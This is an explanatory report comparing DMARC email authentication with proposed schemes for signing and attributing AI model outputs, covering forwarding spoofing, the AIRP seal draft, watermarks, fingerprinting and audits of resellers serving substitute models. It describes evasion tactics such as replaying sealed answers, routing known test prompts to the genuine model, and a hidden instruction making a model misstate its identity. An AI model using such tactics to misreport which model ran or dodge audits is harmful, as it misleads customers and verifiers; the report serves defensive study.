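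Paying for a well-known mail service doesn't guarantee that a domain enforces DMARC. Among domains whose incoming mail appeared to go to Microsoft 365, 89.4% published a DMARC record, after adjusting for site popularity, but only 68.3% of those enforced it. The service can supply the tools, but only the domain owner knows which contractors to authorise to send mail. On its help page, Microsoft tells senders whose mail has bounced to check that each outside service signs with the sender's own domain.

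### Forwarding and mailing lists

A forwarded message usually depends on its DKIM signature to pass DMARC, and mailing lists often break that signature. A list may add its name to the subject line or unsubscribe instructions to the footer, and either can alter the text that the author's server signed. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, call this a structural gap, because a domain's owner cannot list every server that might forward its mail.

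In 2014, criminals with stolen address books were sending spam that appeared to come from AOL and Yahoo users, and the two companies responded by applying DMARC to their users' addresses. According to CircleID (2015), this disrupted nearly every discussion list in the world. When an AOL subscriber posted to a list, the copies failed DMARC at the other members' mail services.

One solution is for the list to rewrite the From field. If Ana at bank.example posts to a gardening list, the list replaces her address with its own before sending out copies, which then pass DMARC under the list's domain. But members see the list as the sender instead of Ana, and the copies would also pass if someone had forged her address and the list's server had accepted the message.

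In *Forward Pass*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023) tested how well forwarding and DMARC work together. They opened accounts at 16 email providers and set up lists on four mailing-list services. They then sent genuine and forged messages through every combination of forwarder and recipient, using domains with each of the three DMARC policies. For each message, they recorded whether it reached the inbox, went to spam or bounced, and whether the provider's web page showed a warning. They counted an attack as successful only if the forgery reached the inbox with no warning.

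The researchers found four kinds of successful attack. The most far-reaching one relied on thousands of organisations renting their email from the same few providers and authorising those providers' servers in their SPF records. A provider is supposed to stop one customer from writing under another's name, and it does check the mail its customers send. But several providers did not apply that check to outside mail that a customer's account forwarded automatically, so a forged message could leave from a server that the victim's SPF record permitted. Outlook also copied the forged From address into MAIL FROM as it forwarded, which produced an aligned SPF pass. By combining such weaknesses, the researchers could impersonate tens of thousands of popular domains, including state.gov and washingtonpost.com.

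Other choices by email providers seemed harmless on their own but made the attacks easier. Ten providers let users forward mail to any address without asking its owner. Gmail, Outlook and Mail.ru were more lenient with mail forwarded by large providers, assuming those providers had already filtered it. Five services put messages that failed DMARC in the spam folder even when the domain's policy was "reject", and let users exempt senders they trusted. An attacker who controlled the forwarding account could use this exemption to forward a forged message to a recipient elsewhere.

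Attackers could also bypass sender warnings. When a message failed DMARC but the domain's policy was "none", Gmail, Onet and Zoho delivered it with a warning. Liu and colleagues got forged messages into Gmail without a warning by routing them through Outlook. Even when a warning appears, it protects only readers who notice and understand it.

The researchers reported their findings to the companies, so the services may no longer behave as they did in the tests. But the incentives have not changed. Liu and colleagues observe that a careless forwarder is not harmed itself, because the forgeries land in other companies' inboxes. A domain owner can limit the damage by relying on DKIM for mail from shared servers, as the current DMARC specification suggests, but this does not help if the forwarder adds a valid signature to the forgery. Three of the providers, including Apple's iCloud, added such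 signatures for domains they hosted.

### Programs that read one message differently

A message usually passes through several programs before anyone reads it. One checks SPF, another checks DKIM, a third compares the results with the From field, and a mail program displays the message. Each has its own code for finding the sender's address, so they can find different addresses in a badly formed message. If a forger sends a message with two From fields, the DMARC software might test attacker.example while the mail program shows bank.example, even though both programs are working as intended. Liu and colleagues credit Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020) with demonstrating a range of attacks that arise from the way email's separate protocols fit together.

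Under Herr and Levine's specification, a message with a missing, malformed or repeated From field cannot achieve alignment, but the receiver decides what to do with it. The large providers have since made that decision for much of the world's mail. Yahoo requires every sender to follow the standard message format, and Google may reject bulk mail that doesn't. Strict format checking prevents the two-field trick, but two programs may still disagree about unusual addresses that the format allows.

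### Why the Authenticated Received Chain did not spread

The group behind DMARC proposed the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) in October 2015 to help legitimate mail get through after forwarders or mailing lists had altered it. ARC became an experimental standard in July 2019. A forwarder that supports ARC checks each message on arrival, writes the result into the header ("DMARC passed for bank.example") and signs that record. Later forwarders add their own records. If the message fails DMARC at the final receiver, the receiver can use these records to see that it passed before a list added its footer, and may accept it.

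A dishonest forwarder can sign a false record. ARC's signatures prove who made each statement, but the receiver must still decide whether to believe it. Adams and Levine, who summarise the lesson as "Signatures Are Not Trust", say that making this decision would have required a reputation system covering thousands of forwarders, and that in ten years nobody managed to build one for the whole Internet. Receivers that used ARC kept short lists of forwarders they trusted. ARC worked well among the servers of a single organisation, where trust already existed.

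ARC also could not show what a forwarder had changed in a message, only that the forwarder had handled it, so a receiver could not tell an added footer from a replaced bank account number.

Seth Blank, an editor of the ARC specification, disputed that the experiment had failed. He argued on the working group's mailing list in early 2026 that ARC was "clearly in use and valuable" and that the IETF should collect data from mailbox providers before abandoning it. The proposal to retire ARC has since stalled. Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026), updated on 22 November, reports that the working group's chair, Barry Leiba, had suggested dropping the draft and returning to the question once DKIM2 is finished. ARC was still an experimental standard at that point.

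### What DKIM2 would change

DKIM2, the draft successor to DKIM, also uses a signed chain but requires less trust from the receiver. A forwarder that alters a message must attach instructions for undoing the alteration, which the draft by Clayton and colleagues calls a recipe. If the gardening list adds a footer to Ana's message, the receiver can use the recipe to remove the footer, recover the text that Ana's server signed and check the original signature. The receiver can also see exactly what the list added.

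Each signature also covers the envelope addresses for that stage of delivery. This is meant to stop replay, in which a spammer gets one validly signed message and sends out huge numbers of copies. Levine's message *What do do with ARC* explains that it also makes a malicious forwarder less dangerous. Such a forwarder could claim under ARC to have received any message, but under DKIM2 it would need a recent signed message that somebody had actually sent to it.

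The draft also adds a version of DMARC's comparison to the signature standard. Whoever writes or rewrites the From field must add the next signature under a domain that matches the address there. A mailing list that replaces Ana's address with its own would have to sign for the new address, and the recipe would preserve the old one.

With DKIM2, a receiver still has to judge whether a forwarder's changes are objectionable. DKIM2 is unfinished, and the IETF had not approved it as a standard by November 2026. Its three authors work for Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, so at least two of the companies that could require its use helped write it.

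### What made adoption possible

DMARC was easy to try because a domain owner could start with a policy of "none", which put no mail at risk. The owner also did not need an agreement with each receiver, a feature Herr and Levine describe as essential at the scale of the Internet. But both were already true in 2018, when about one in twenty popular domains had a DMARC record.

Adoption rose much faster where someone could require it. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and to move to a policy of "reject". DMARC adoption among those agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of national rules. Google had similar power over commercial senders. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Wen, and a shop that wants to reach them has to follow Google's rules. A small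 mail provider that rejected misaligned messages on its own would mainly have annoyed its customers, who would have missed mail that other providers delivered.

Domain owners also seem to have done little more than receivers required. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft required a DMARC record but accepted a policy of "none". According to a press release on the EasyDMARC report, carried by Eagle Country, 523,921 domains had valid records in 2023, before the bulk-sender rules, compared with 937,931 in early 2026. The number that enforced a policy rose from 233,249 to 411,935, but their share of the domains with records barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

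## Applying the matching test to developers and deployers

DMARC compares the name a reader sees with a name SPF or DKIM authenticated. The same comparison can work for an AI output that shows an organisation's name and carries a signature. In a bank's chat window, for example, it can confirm that the bank authorised an answer, but it can't determine which laboratory's model wrote it. The comparison is impossible if the output shows no name, as with text pasted into a forum.

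### DMARC's parts and their AI counterparts

| In DMARC | For an AI output | Main weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| From domain | Claimed origin | Many outputs don't carry one |
| Signing domain | Output signer | The signer may be the deployer, the laboratory, the cloud company or a labelling firm |
| Organisational domain | The company behind several names | Product names have no hierarchy to search |
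| Policy record | A promise to sign everything | Signatures can still get lost on the way |
| Mail receiver | Verifier | Often nobody checks the output before a person reads it |

DMARC can compare DKIM's signing domain with the From domain because both are domain names. Herr and Levine require any authentication method that DMARC later adopts to produce a domain too, so that DMARC can make the same comparison.

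The signatures that AI companies already use give an outsider nothing to compare. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, reports that Anthropic signs the passages of reasoning that its model Claude returns. Google does the same for Gemini 3 and also signs the model's calls to outside tools. The customer's software sends this material back with its next request, and the company checks the signature to confirm that its own model produced it. Gemini 3 Pro rejects the request if a required signature is missing. Only the company that signed the material can check the signature, which is consistent with Flores's remark that he knew of no provider signing its responses for recipients. The survey also covers OpenAI and Amazon, neither of which signs tool calls.

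European rules are making signed labels more common, but the labels need not name anyone. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI systems to mark outputs so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. According to the European Commission, this duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary guide to complying. Companies that adopt it attach a digitally signed record to images, recordings, videos and any text in a file format that can hold one. The record must indicate whether the content is AI-generated. The code only encourages companies to include their own name and the AI system's name, and it leaves the model's name optional.

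The code also lets a company rely on marks from the laboratory that supplied the model, or from a firm that specialises in marking. A valid signature on the bank's video advertisement might therefore belong to a firm the viewer has never heard of. The verifier would need to know about the bank's contract with that firm to link the signature to the bank, just as a mail receiver would need to know about a bank's contract with a newsletter firm.

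The organisational domain is hard to reproduce for brand names. DMARC can search upward from news.bank.example because whoever registered bank.example controls the names below it. A product name like "Composer 2" has no such structure linking it to Cursor, the coding tool that offers the model, or to Anysphere, the company that made Cursor. A scheme for AI outputs could avoid this problem by expressing every claimed origin as a domain name. But people would still mostly see the brand, and DMARC has the same weakness because it doesn't check the free-text names that mail programs show beside addresses.

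The verifier is also in a weaker position than a mail server, which handles every message before the reader does and can refuse it. Under the European code, each company provides a free tool for checking whether its own system made a piece of content, so someone with a text of unknown origin would have to try one company's tool after another. Companies may restrict their tools for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists and public authorities, because the results are less reliable.

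### Outputs that carry no name

The most important difference from email is that an AI output need not claim to come from anyone. Every valid email has exactly one From field, and a receiver can refuse a message that lacks one. Text in general has no similar rule. If the bank's customer copies the chatbot's answer into a forum, only the characters are copied, and the European code acknowledges that free-form text cannot carry metadata. A forum that required a signed origin would have to refuse nearly everything people write.

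A screenshot is a little different because it may show the bank's logo, which a person understands as a claim about who wrote the answer. But the image file has no field where software can look up that claim. Anyone can also crop the logo out, or add it above an answer the chatbot never gave.

Some outputs instead show several names. A chat window might display the bank's logo, a name for the assistant and the words "powered by" followed by the laboratory's name. The verifier needs a fixed rule for which of these is the claimed origin. If a signature could match any displayed name, an impostor could show the bank's logo prominently, put his own company's name in small print and sign as that company. DMARC's designers rejected the Sender field partly to prevent this kind of trick.

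For model responses, Flores solves the problem by taking the claimed origin from the recipient. His verifier uses only the keys of the provider it intended to contact. He explains that DKIM can safely let a signature name its own signer because DMARC later compares that name with one from elsewhere in the message. His scheme has no later comparison, so he doesn't let the response determine which key the verifier uses. This works when the recipient began the exchange, but not for a forum reader who finds the text a week later, because that reader never contacted a provider.

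So the matching test can expose the false use of a name, but it can't trace an anonymous output. Suppose somebody uses a chatbot to write a false rumour that the bank is about to fail, and posts it without attribution. There is no claimed origin to compare with anything. An investigator would need evidence from the text itself or from records that somebody else has kept, and each of the available methods has serious limits:

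- **Watermarks** are patterns that the model's operator hides in the choice of words. The European code calls for them in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, but accepts that they may be less reliable there than in very long text. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* points out that paraphrasing can remove a watermark and that attackers can imitate one.
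- **Ledgers** are a provider's complete records of what its model has written. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) uses one to define the ideal case, in which a text counts as the model's only if it exactly matches part of a recorded response. A ledger covers only one provider's model, and keeping it means storing everybody's conversations.
- **Fingerprints** are traits that distinguish one model from another. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a classifier that matched full chat responses to the right one of five models 97% of the time, where guessing would achieve 20%. That result depends on long texts and a short list of suspects. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words fit a geometric shape unique to that model. The method needs those probabilities, which pasted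 text doesn't include.

The European code's drafters judged that forensic methods, which look for signs of AI in content that has lost its marks, were not yet mature enough to satisfy the law. Even a perfect forensic method would identify the model or provider behind the content, not the person who requested it.

### Two signatures on the bank's answer

Now suppose that the customer is in the bank's chat window and that both the bank and the laboratory have signed the answer about the loan. The bank signs as bank.example and the laboratory as lab.example. The window shows the bank's name, so the claimed origin is bank.example. DMARC's rule gives these results:

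| Signer | Claimed origin | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| bank.example | bank.example | Yes |
| lab.example | bank.example | No |

One aligned signature is enough, so the answer passes. The pass shows that the bank authorised the use of its name for this answer. The answer would still pass if the laboratory's signature were missing or came from a different laboratory, because only aligned signatures count. If only the laboratory had signed, the answer would fail, even though the bank had hired the laboratory to produce it.

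Companies that send email through Amazon's mailing service, SES, are in much the same position as the bank. According to AWS's *Manual DKIM signing in Amazon SES*, every message the service sends has a signature from amazonses.com. If the customer also signs under its own domain, the message carries two signatures, and AWS tells customers they can ignore the amazonses.com one. The MAIL FROM address is also at a subdomain of amazonses.com by default, as AWS explains in its advice on alignment, so an SPF pass is for Amazon's domain rather than the customer's. With those settings, the message passes DMARC only because of the customer's own signature.

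That advice makes sense for email, because a reader rarely cares whose servers delivered a newsletter. But the bank may care a great deal about whose model produced an output, since it may have tested only one laboratory's model. The laboratory's signature is evidence of this, but to use it, a verifier would have to run a second test that compares the signature with a separate claim about who the developer is. That test requires the chat window to name the developer and the developer to be able to sign, and in practice either condition can fail.

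For example, VentureBeat reports that Cursor announced its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Within hours, a user named Fynn intercepted the Cursor tool's network traffic and found a model identifier that contained "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed the connection, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and describes how Cursor trained it further.

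If Cursor had signed Composer 2's outputs, they would have passed the matching test both before and after the disclosure. Every signature would have matched the displayed name, because Cursor was the deployer and had made no claim about Moonshot.

Moonshot probably couldn't have signed the outputs itself. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's statement that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. If the outputs went directly from Fireworks to Cursor, Moonshot never handled them. It could have given Fireworks a signing key, much as a bank gives one to the firm that sends its newsletters. But Fireworks could use that key to sign any model's output, so the signature would show only that Moonshot had let Fireworks use its name.

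Who counts as the developer of Composer 2 is also debatable. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that about a quarter of the computing that went into the model came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. An accurate label would probably have to name both companies.

If the bank adds a legal notice to the laboratory's text before showing it to the customer, the laboratory's signature no longer matches what the customer sees, just as a mailing list's footer can break a DKIM signature. The bank can sign the edited text, so the answer still passes the matching test. But checking the laboratory's signature requires the original text, so the bank would have to keep a copy or mark where that text begins and ends.

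The bank has other ways to investigate the developer. *One Token Is Enough* describes one, LLMmap, which distinguishes 42 model versions by their replies to eight specially designed questions. A test like this could show the bank that its supplier has switched models. It would be weaker evidence about an answer from last Tuesday, because the supplier may have used a different model then.

### Two customers of one agent platform

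The danger that relaxed alignment poses to clients of a shared domain, such as the shop at host.example, also applies to AI agents. Suppose a platform that hosts AI agents gives each customer a name under its own domain. One customer holds a.platform.example and another holds b.platform.example, and each has a signing key for its own name. An airline receives a refund request that claims to come from a.platform.example but carries a valid signature from b.platform.example. If the airline applies DMARC's relaxed rule, the result depends on which organisational domain the tree walk finds for each name:

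| Records in the DNS | Organisational domain of a | Organisational domain of b | Can each sign for the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| platform.example has a record with no psd tag, and neither customer has used psd=n | platform.example | platform.example | Yes |
| platform.example has a record with psd=y | a.platform.example | b.platform.example | No |
| platform.example has a record with no psd tag, and a.platform.example has one with psd=n | a.platform.example | platform.example | No |
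| Each customer has an ordinary record, and platform.example has none | a.platform.example | b.platform.example | No |

In the first row, the airline accepts `b`'s signature as proof that `a` authorised the request. The platform protects all its customers by publishing `psd=y`.

If the platform does nothing, a customer can protect itself by publishing psd=n. That one record blocks forgery in both directions between it and another customer, because the two then have different organisational domains. It doesn't protect the platform's other customers from each other. If c.platform.example also exists and neither b nor c has published psd=n, they can still sign for each other.

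The arrangement in the last row is safe, but if the platform later publishes an ordinary record at platform.example, perhaps to satisfy Gmail's rules for bulk senders, the tree walk will start to treat all its customers as one organisation. The customers might not notice, because their own records would not change.

The platform may also sign every request itself as platform.example. Without a psd tag, that signature aligns with every customer's name, and only the platform's internal checks stop one customer from sending requests as another. If the platform adds psd=y, its signature no longer aligns with any customer's name. It then has to sign each request under the name of the customer that made it, which is more work but gives the airline better evidence.

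The psd=y tag can make it harder to authenticate the platform's own mail. The maintainers of the Public Suffix List invite domain owners to apply for a listing if they give subdomains to parties that don't trust one another, but Word to the Wise's *Don’t add your domain to the Public Suffix List* (2025) warns that a listed domain loses relaxed alignment with its own subdomains. For instance, a company that writes from hello@platform.example and collects delivery errors at bounces.platform.example can no longer get an aligned SPF pass. The psd=y tag has the same effect under the tree walk, but an owner can reverse it by changing a DNS record, whereas removal from the list takes effect only as programs update their copies. A platform can avoid the problem by using one domain for its own business and another for its customers.

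### How much a missing signature counts

An output may show the bank's name but lack a valid signature. How suspicious the verifier should be of it depends on how often genuine outputs arrive with their signatures intact.

Let r be the share of genuine outputs that arrive with a valid, matching signature, and assume that impostors never have one. A genuine output then lacks a signature with probability 1 − r, while an impostor's output lacks one with probability 1. The absence of a signature therefore favours an impostor by this factor:

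- likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − r)

The verifier multiplies the earlier odds that the output came from an impostor by this ratio to get the new odds. The table uses illustrative values of r and an assumed impostor rate of 1 in 100 among outputs showing the bank's name.

| r | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an unsigned output is an impostor's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 to 1 | About 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 to 1 | About 9% |
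| 0.3 | About 1.4 to 1 | About 1.4% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1% |

At r = 0.3, a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery. Even at r = 0.99, a verifier that rejected every unsigned output would reject about as many genuine outputs as forgeries, because genuine outputs are so much more common overall. This may help explain why the DMARC specification tells receivers to look for other evidence before they reject a message.

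The value of r is s × k, where s is the share of outputs that the organisation signs and k is the share of those signatures that survive until somebody checks them. A promise to sign everything, such as the "all" policy in Flores's draft, raises s to 1 if the organisation keeps it, but does not affect k.

Suppose the bank has been signing half of its chatbot's answers and now signs all of them. If 98% of signatures survive, r rises from 0.49 to 0.98, and the ratio for a missing signature rises from about 2 to 50. If only 30% survive, r rises from 0.15 to 0.3, and the ratio rises from about 1.2 to 1.4. These figures, which are also illustrative, suggest that a promise to sign is useful when the output travels directly from the bank's server to software that checks it, but nearly useless for text that people copy and paste, or for pictures on any website that removes labels from uploaded files.

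The verifier also needs a rough estimate of r. In email, a domain's owner can estimate it from aggregate reports. Flores's draft has no equivalent reports, so a provider could promise to sign everything without learning how often its signatures are lost in transit.

The assumption that impostors never have a matching signature can fail too, for example if an attacker steals a key or shares a badly configured platform with the victim. If a fraction f of impostor outputs have a matching signature, the ratio for a missing signature falls to (1 − f) / (1 − r). More seriously, a matching signature is no longer conclusive. It favours a genuine output by r / f, which is 9 to 1 if r is 0.9 and f is 0.1.

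### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model. Kimi K2.5 is an example, and its licence allows commercial use. The developer can sign only the responses it serves itself. Others who run the model may sign under their own names or leave the outputs unsigned.

Including a signing key with the weights would not help, because anyone who downloaded it could sign any text in the developer's name. The European code excuses companies from its requirement to protect signing keys where secure handling isn't possible, such as in software that runs on the user's own machine. For models under free and open-source licences, it is enough under the code to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks. A watermark that the software adds while choosing each word is not much more secure, because anyone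 who runs the weights with different software can leave that step out.

What a missing signature means for an open-weight model depends on the exact claim. Suppose a laboratory serves 30% of all the text that its open model produces, signs all of it and loses no signatures. The other 70% comes from people who run the model unsigned. If the claim is that the model wrote a text, then r is 0.3, and a missing signature counts against the claim by only about 1.4 to 1. If the claim is that the laboratory's own service returned the text, then r is 1, and a missing signature rules it out. A verifier that confused the two claims might conclude that the model hadn't written a text when it had.

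People who want to avoid attribution can therefore choose an open-weight model and leave its output unsigned and unnamed. Signatures from the large laboratories would not help trace that output. But the matching test for the bank's name doesn't depend on which model an impostor used. A criminal who runs an open model behind a copy of the bank's chat window still can't produce a signature that matches bank.example. The bank can run the same model on its own servers, sign the answers as bank.example and pass the test.

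## Signed model responses and proof of which model ran

A serving provider can sign each response together with the name of the model it claims to have used. The recipient can then check who signed the response and whether anyone has changed it since. But the provider could sign a false model name, and an audit in late 2025 found signs that some resellers charge for one model and run another. Stronger evidence of which model ran requires special hardware, extra computing or the developer's cooperation.

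Flores posted his AIDP draft on 3 August 2026 and replaced it four days later with *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026), because another protocol was already using the acronym. The new draft also fixes several weaknesses in the old one. Under it, if the bank's chatbot passes a customer's question to the cloud company, at cloud.example, and asks for the laboratory's model, the cloud company signs the response and the bank's software checks it.

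### What the provider signs

Flores calls his signature a seal. For an answer that arrives a few words at a time, the provider signs a block of text like this one (with the two random-looking values shortened):

```
airp-seal/v1
register-entry:cloud.example.entry
selector:autumn
alg:ed25519
model:lab-model-3-2026-09-01
provider:cloud.example
exchange-id:q8ZrT1...
request-digest:sha-256=Jx4kP9...
signed-at:2026-11-20T10:15:00Z
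content-length:28

Your loan rate is 6 percent.
```

The selector identifies one of the provider's keys, as in DKIM, and the signature algorithm is Ed25519. The exchange identifier is a random value that the bank sent with its question. The request digest is a hash of the question as the cloud company received it. The AIDP draft had neither an exchange identifier nor a request digest.

The fields always appear in this order, and no value may contain a line break, so nobody can add an extra field. The content length shows exactly how much text the signature covers. DKIM can tolerate changes in spacing, but here adding a single space to the answer invalidates the signature.

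AIDP's signature covered only the assistant's text, which the verifier had to extract from the surrounding data. Two verifiers could disagree about whether a refusal or a call to an outside tool was part of that text, and so reach different verdicts on the same signature. In AIRP, the provider signs the whole response if it arrives in one piece, but only the pieces of text selected by a published rule if it is streamed. The draft's two sample rules leave out tool calls and the model's reasoning, so an intermediary could change the amount in a streamed refund instruction without breaking the seal.

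A provider cannot sign a streamed answer until the model has finished writing it, so under AIRP the provider sends two seals. The first contains no answer text but lets the verifier check the provider, key and model name before showing anything to the customer. The second covers the complete text. If it never arrives, the verifier must report an incomplete exchange, though the cause may be only a dropped connection.

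A seal also can't distinguish between versions that share a model name. If a provider serves several versions as "lab-model-3", the seal shows only that the provider attributes the answer to one of them. Flores recommends a separate name for each fixed set of weights.

### The register and the DNS record

Flores's counterpart to an SPF record is the Serving Register, a signed file that an organisation called a registrar would publish. Each provider's entry contains:

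- its name and status, which can be active, probationary or revoked
- the web addresses that may answer for it
- the models it serves
- its public keys
- its sealing policy, either "all" or "none"

The register has an expiry time, which Flores recommends setting to one hour. A verifier with an expired copy must get a new one before it can attribute any response, so a revoked provider can't benefit from old copies for long.

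The provider also publishes a DNS record under its own domain:

`_airp.cloud.example TXT "v=airp1; e=cloud.example.entry; r=https://register.example/airp; p=all; k=Ur9dK3..."`

The "e" tag identifies the provider's entry, "r" gives the register's address and "p" repeats the sealing policy. The "k" tag, new in AIRP, is a hash of the provider's public keys, so a registrar can't invent an entry with its own keys.

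A provider with the policy "all" promises to seal every response, so the verifier must not attribute an unsealed response to that provider. Under "none", an unsealed response is simply unsigned. If the register and the DNS record disagree, the verifier applies "all". If the DNS query fails, the verifier uses the policy in the register, because an attacker who can remove seals can often block DNS queries too.

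### The checks, in order

The bank's software carries out these checks:

1. **Entry.** Find the register entry of cloud.example, the provider that the bank meant to contact. Refuse to attribute the response if the seal names a different entry or if the keys in the entry don't match the "k" tag.
2. **Status.** Refuse if the entry is missing or revoked.
3. **Presence.** If there is no seal, apply the sealing policy.
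4. **Freshness.** Reject a seal dated more than 300 seconds before or after the response arrived.
5. **Signature.** Find the key that the selector picks out, make sure that it was in good standing, and test the signature.
6. **Provider.** Check that the provider's name in the seal is the one in the entry.
7. **Model.** Check that the entry lists the model named in the seal.
8. **Address.** Check that the entry lists the web address the bank contacted. If it doesn't but the signature is valid, report that the response came through a relay.
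9. **Request.** Compare the request digest with a hash of the question the bank sent, and report any difference.

The first check is the main departure from email, because it takes the place of DMARC's later comparison with the From field.

Suppose attacker.example has a genuine entry in the register and intercepts the bank's request. It returns a false answer with a seal that names its own entry. If the verifier looked up that entry, it would find a valid key, a matching provider name and a listed model. But in Flores's words, a signed object that selects its own authority "proves only self-consistency". The verifier looks up cloud.example instead, finds that the seal names a different entry, and does not attribute the answer.

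The names must match exactly, so Flores doesn't need an equivalent of DMARC's organisational domain or its tree walk. But the bank has to enter the right domain in its configuration. If a programmer copied a lookalike address from a fraudulent setup guide, every check could still pass.

None of the nine checks compares the model named in the seal with the model the bank asked for. Step 7 establishes only that the provider has registered the model. The bank's software has to make the comparison itself, and Flores's argument depends on someone making it. He considers a router that takes a request for an expensive model and sends it to a cheap one. The router has three options. It can drop the seal, which counts as a failure under the policy "all". It can try to forge one, but it lacks the provider's key. Or it can pass on the genuine seal, which names the cheap model and so reveals the substitution,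 but only to software that compares the two models.

This is also why AIRP accepts relayed responses. AIDP rejected any response from an unregistered address, even one with a valid seal, so honest routers had no acceptable way to relay it.

### Replayed answers and altered questions

A signature stays valid when somebody copies the message, so an attacker can reuse an old response. Suppose the bank asks every few minutes whether a certain transfer looks fraudulent. An intermediary saves a signed "no" and returns it half an hour later, after the facts have changed. This attack would have worked under AIDP, because a seal remained fresh for an hour and nothing connected it to a particular request.

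AIRP shortens the period to five minutes and adds the exchange identifier. The bank generates a new random value for each request, and the cloud company must copy it into the seal. The saved "no" has the wrong value, so the bank rejects it even if it is only seconds old. Providers therefore can't store a sealed answer and serve it to several customers.

An intermediary could replace the bank's question with its own, keep the bank's exchange identifier, and return a validly sealed answer to the wrong question. The request digest reveals the change. Flores has the verifier report the change rather than refuse the response, because legitimate intermediaries often add instructions or background documents to a request.

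These protections work for the bank because it knows what it sent. If the bank later shows the response to a regulator, the regulator can confirm that the cloud company signed it, but would need the bank's records to tell whether it came from the exchange in dispute.

### Who signs responses now

Like AIDP, AIRP is one person's draft without official standing, and it still has no working public register. Flores has published working verification software with a mock provider for testing, and two demonstration domains have DNS records. The software doesn't yet handle the first of the two seals on a streamed answer. En Nakhai's *The Crovia Seal* (2026), another draft with a similar aim, is also one person's work.

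Flores knew of no provider that signs its responses, but a few specialised ones do, in formats of their own. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) had already described one of them, EigenAI, in February. Its operator, EigenLabs, attaches a signature to every response. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, the company joins four items without any separators and signs the result:

- message = network number + model name + prompt + output

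The verifier recovers the signer's address from the signature and compares it with the address EigenLabs has published. As in Flores's procedure, the response doesn't determine which authority the verifier trusts.

Because the signed text has no separators between the prompt and the output, a dishonest customer could move words from the end of a question to the start of the answer and still have a valid signature. In the company's own example, the prompt is "HelloWorld" and the output is "AI response here". The signed text would be identical if the prompt were "Hello" and the output "WorldAI response here". The signed text also has no time or exchange identifier, so an intermediary could answer a repeated question with an old response. Flores's line breaks, content length and exchange identifier prevent both problems.

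### When the signer itself names the wrong model

The seal can expose a dishonest router because the router doesn't hold the signing key. The cloud company does hold it, so it could run a cheaper model, sign a response that names the expensive one, and pass all nine checks. The bank would have lasting proof that the company made the statement, but the seal wouldn't reveal that it was false.

Even with that proof, a provider can disown an awkward seal by falsely reporting that its key was stolen. A theft report invalidates every seal made with the key, whatever its date. This is sensible after a real theft, because the thief can backdate seals, but an outsider can't tell a real theft from an invented one. Flores advises recipients who may need the evidence later to keep the verdict they reached at the time, along with the copy of the register they used.

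To discover the substitution in the first place, a bank without access to the provider's computers can only send questions and study the answers.

### Testing an endpoint by its answers

One of the standard methods is a test that Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2024. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain the calculation. Let k(x, y) be the number of positions at which answers x and y have the same token (a word or part of a word). Then:

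- difference = average k within the service's answers + average k within the trusted answers − 2 × average k between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, so the difference is near zero. To check whether a larger difference could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates it each time. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the original, that is evidence that the sets came from different models.

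Cai and colleagues tested this and other methods against providers that try to save money without getting caught. A common way to do this is quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. On smaller models, the test detected quantised copies in less than 20% of trials, and usually in about 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

Classifiers trained on 10,000 texts from each version of four models did no better. They correctly distinguished quantised copies from originals about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. An earlier study had reached about 98% with the same kind of classifier when the texts came from entirely different models. Asking the model what it is also failed, because models usually gave their family name and developer but rarely their size, and a provider could change the reply with a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA".

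A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or substitute the cheap model for a small share of requests. Either tactic makes the substitution harder to detect and still saves the provider some money.

### What audits of resold access found

Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't sell access to their models everywhere, so resellers offer it unofficially. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services used across 187 research papers. They examined three popular ones between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models, which gave 24 endpoints to test.

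The researchers identified the models with LLMmap, the fingerprinting method that compares models' answers to specially chosen questions. It matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) to a model other than the advertised one. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from its normal ones. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

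Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints they built, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged genuine endpoints in 3% of trials and missed substitutions in 5%. At a 3% error rate, fewer than one of 24 genuine endpoints should be flagged on average, so chance is a poor explanation for 11. Individual matches are less certain. The supposed GLM-4-9B endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, where a model that small should have done much worse. The resellers may have sent it only some of the questions, or LLMmap may have misidentified the model.

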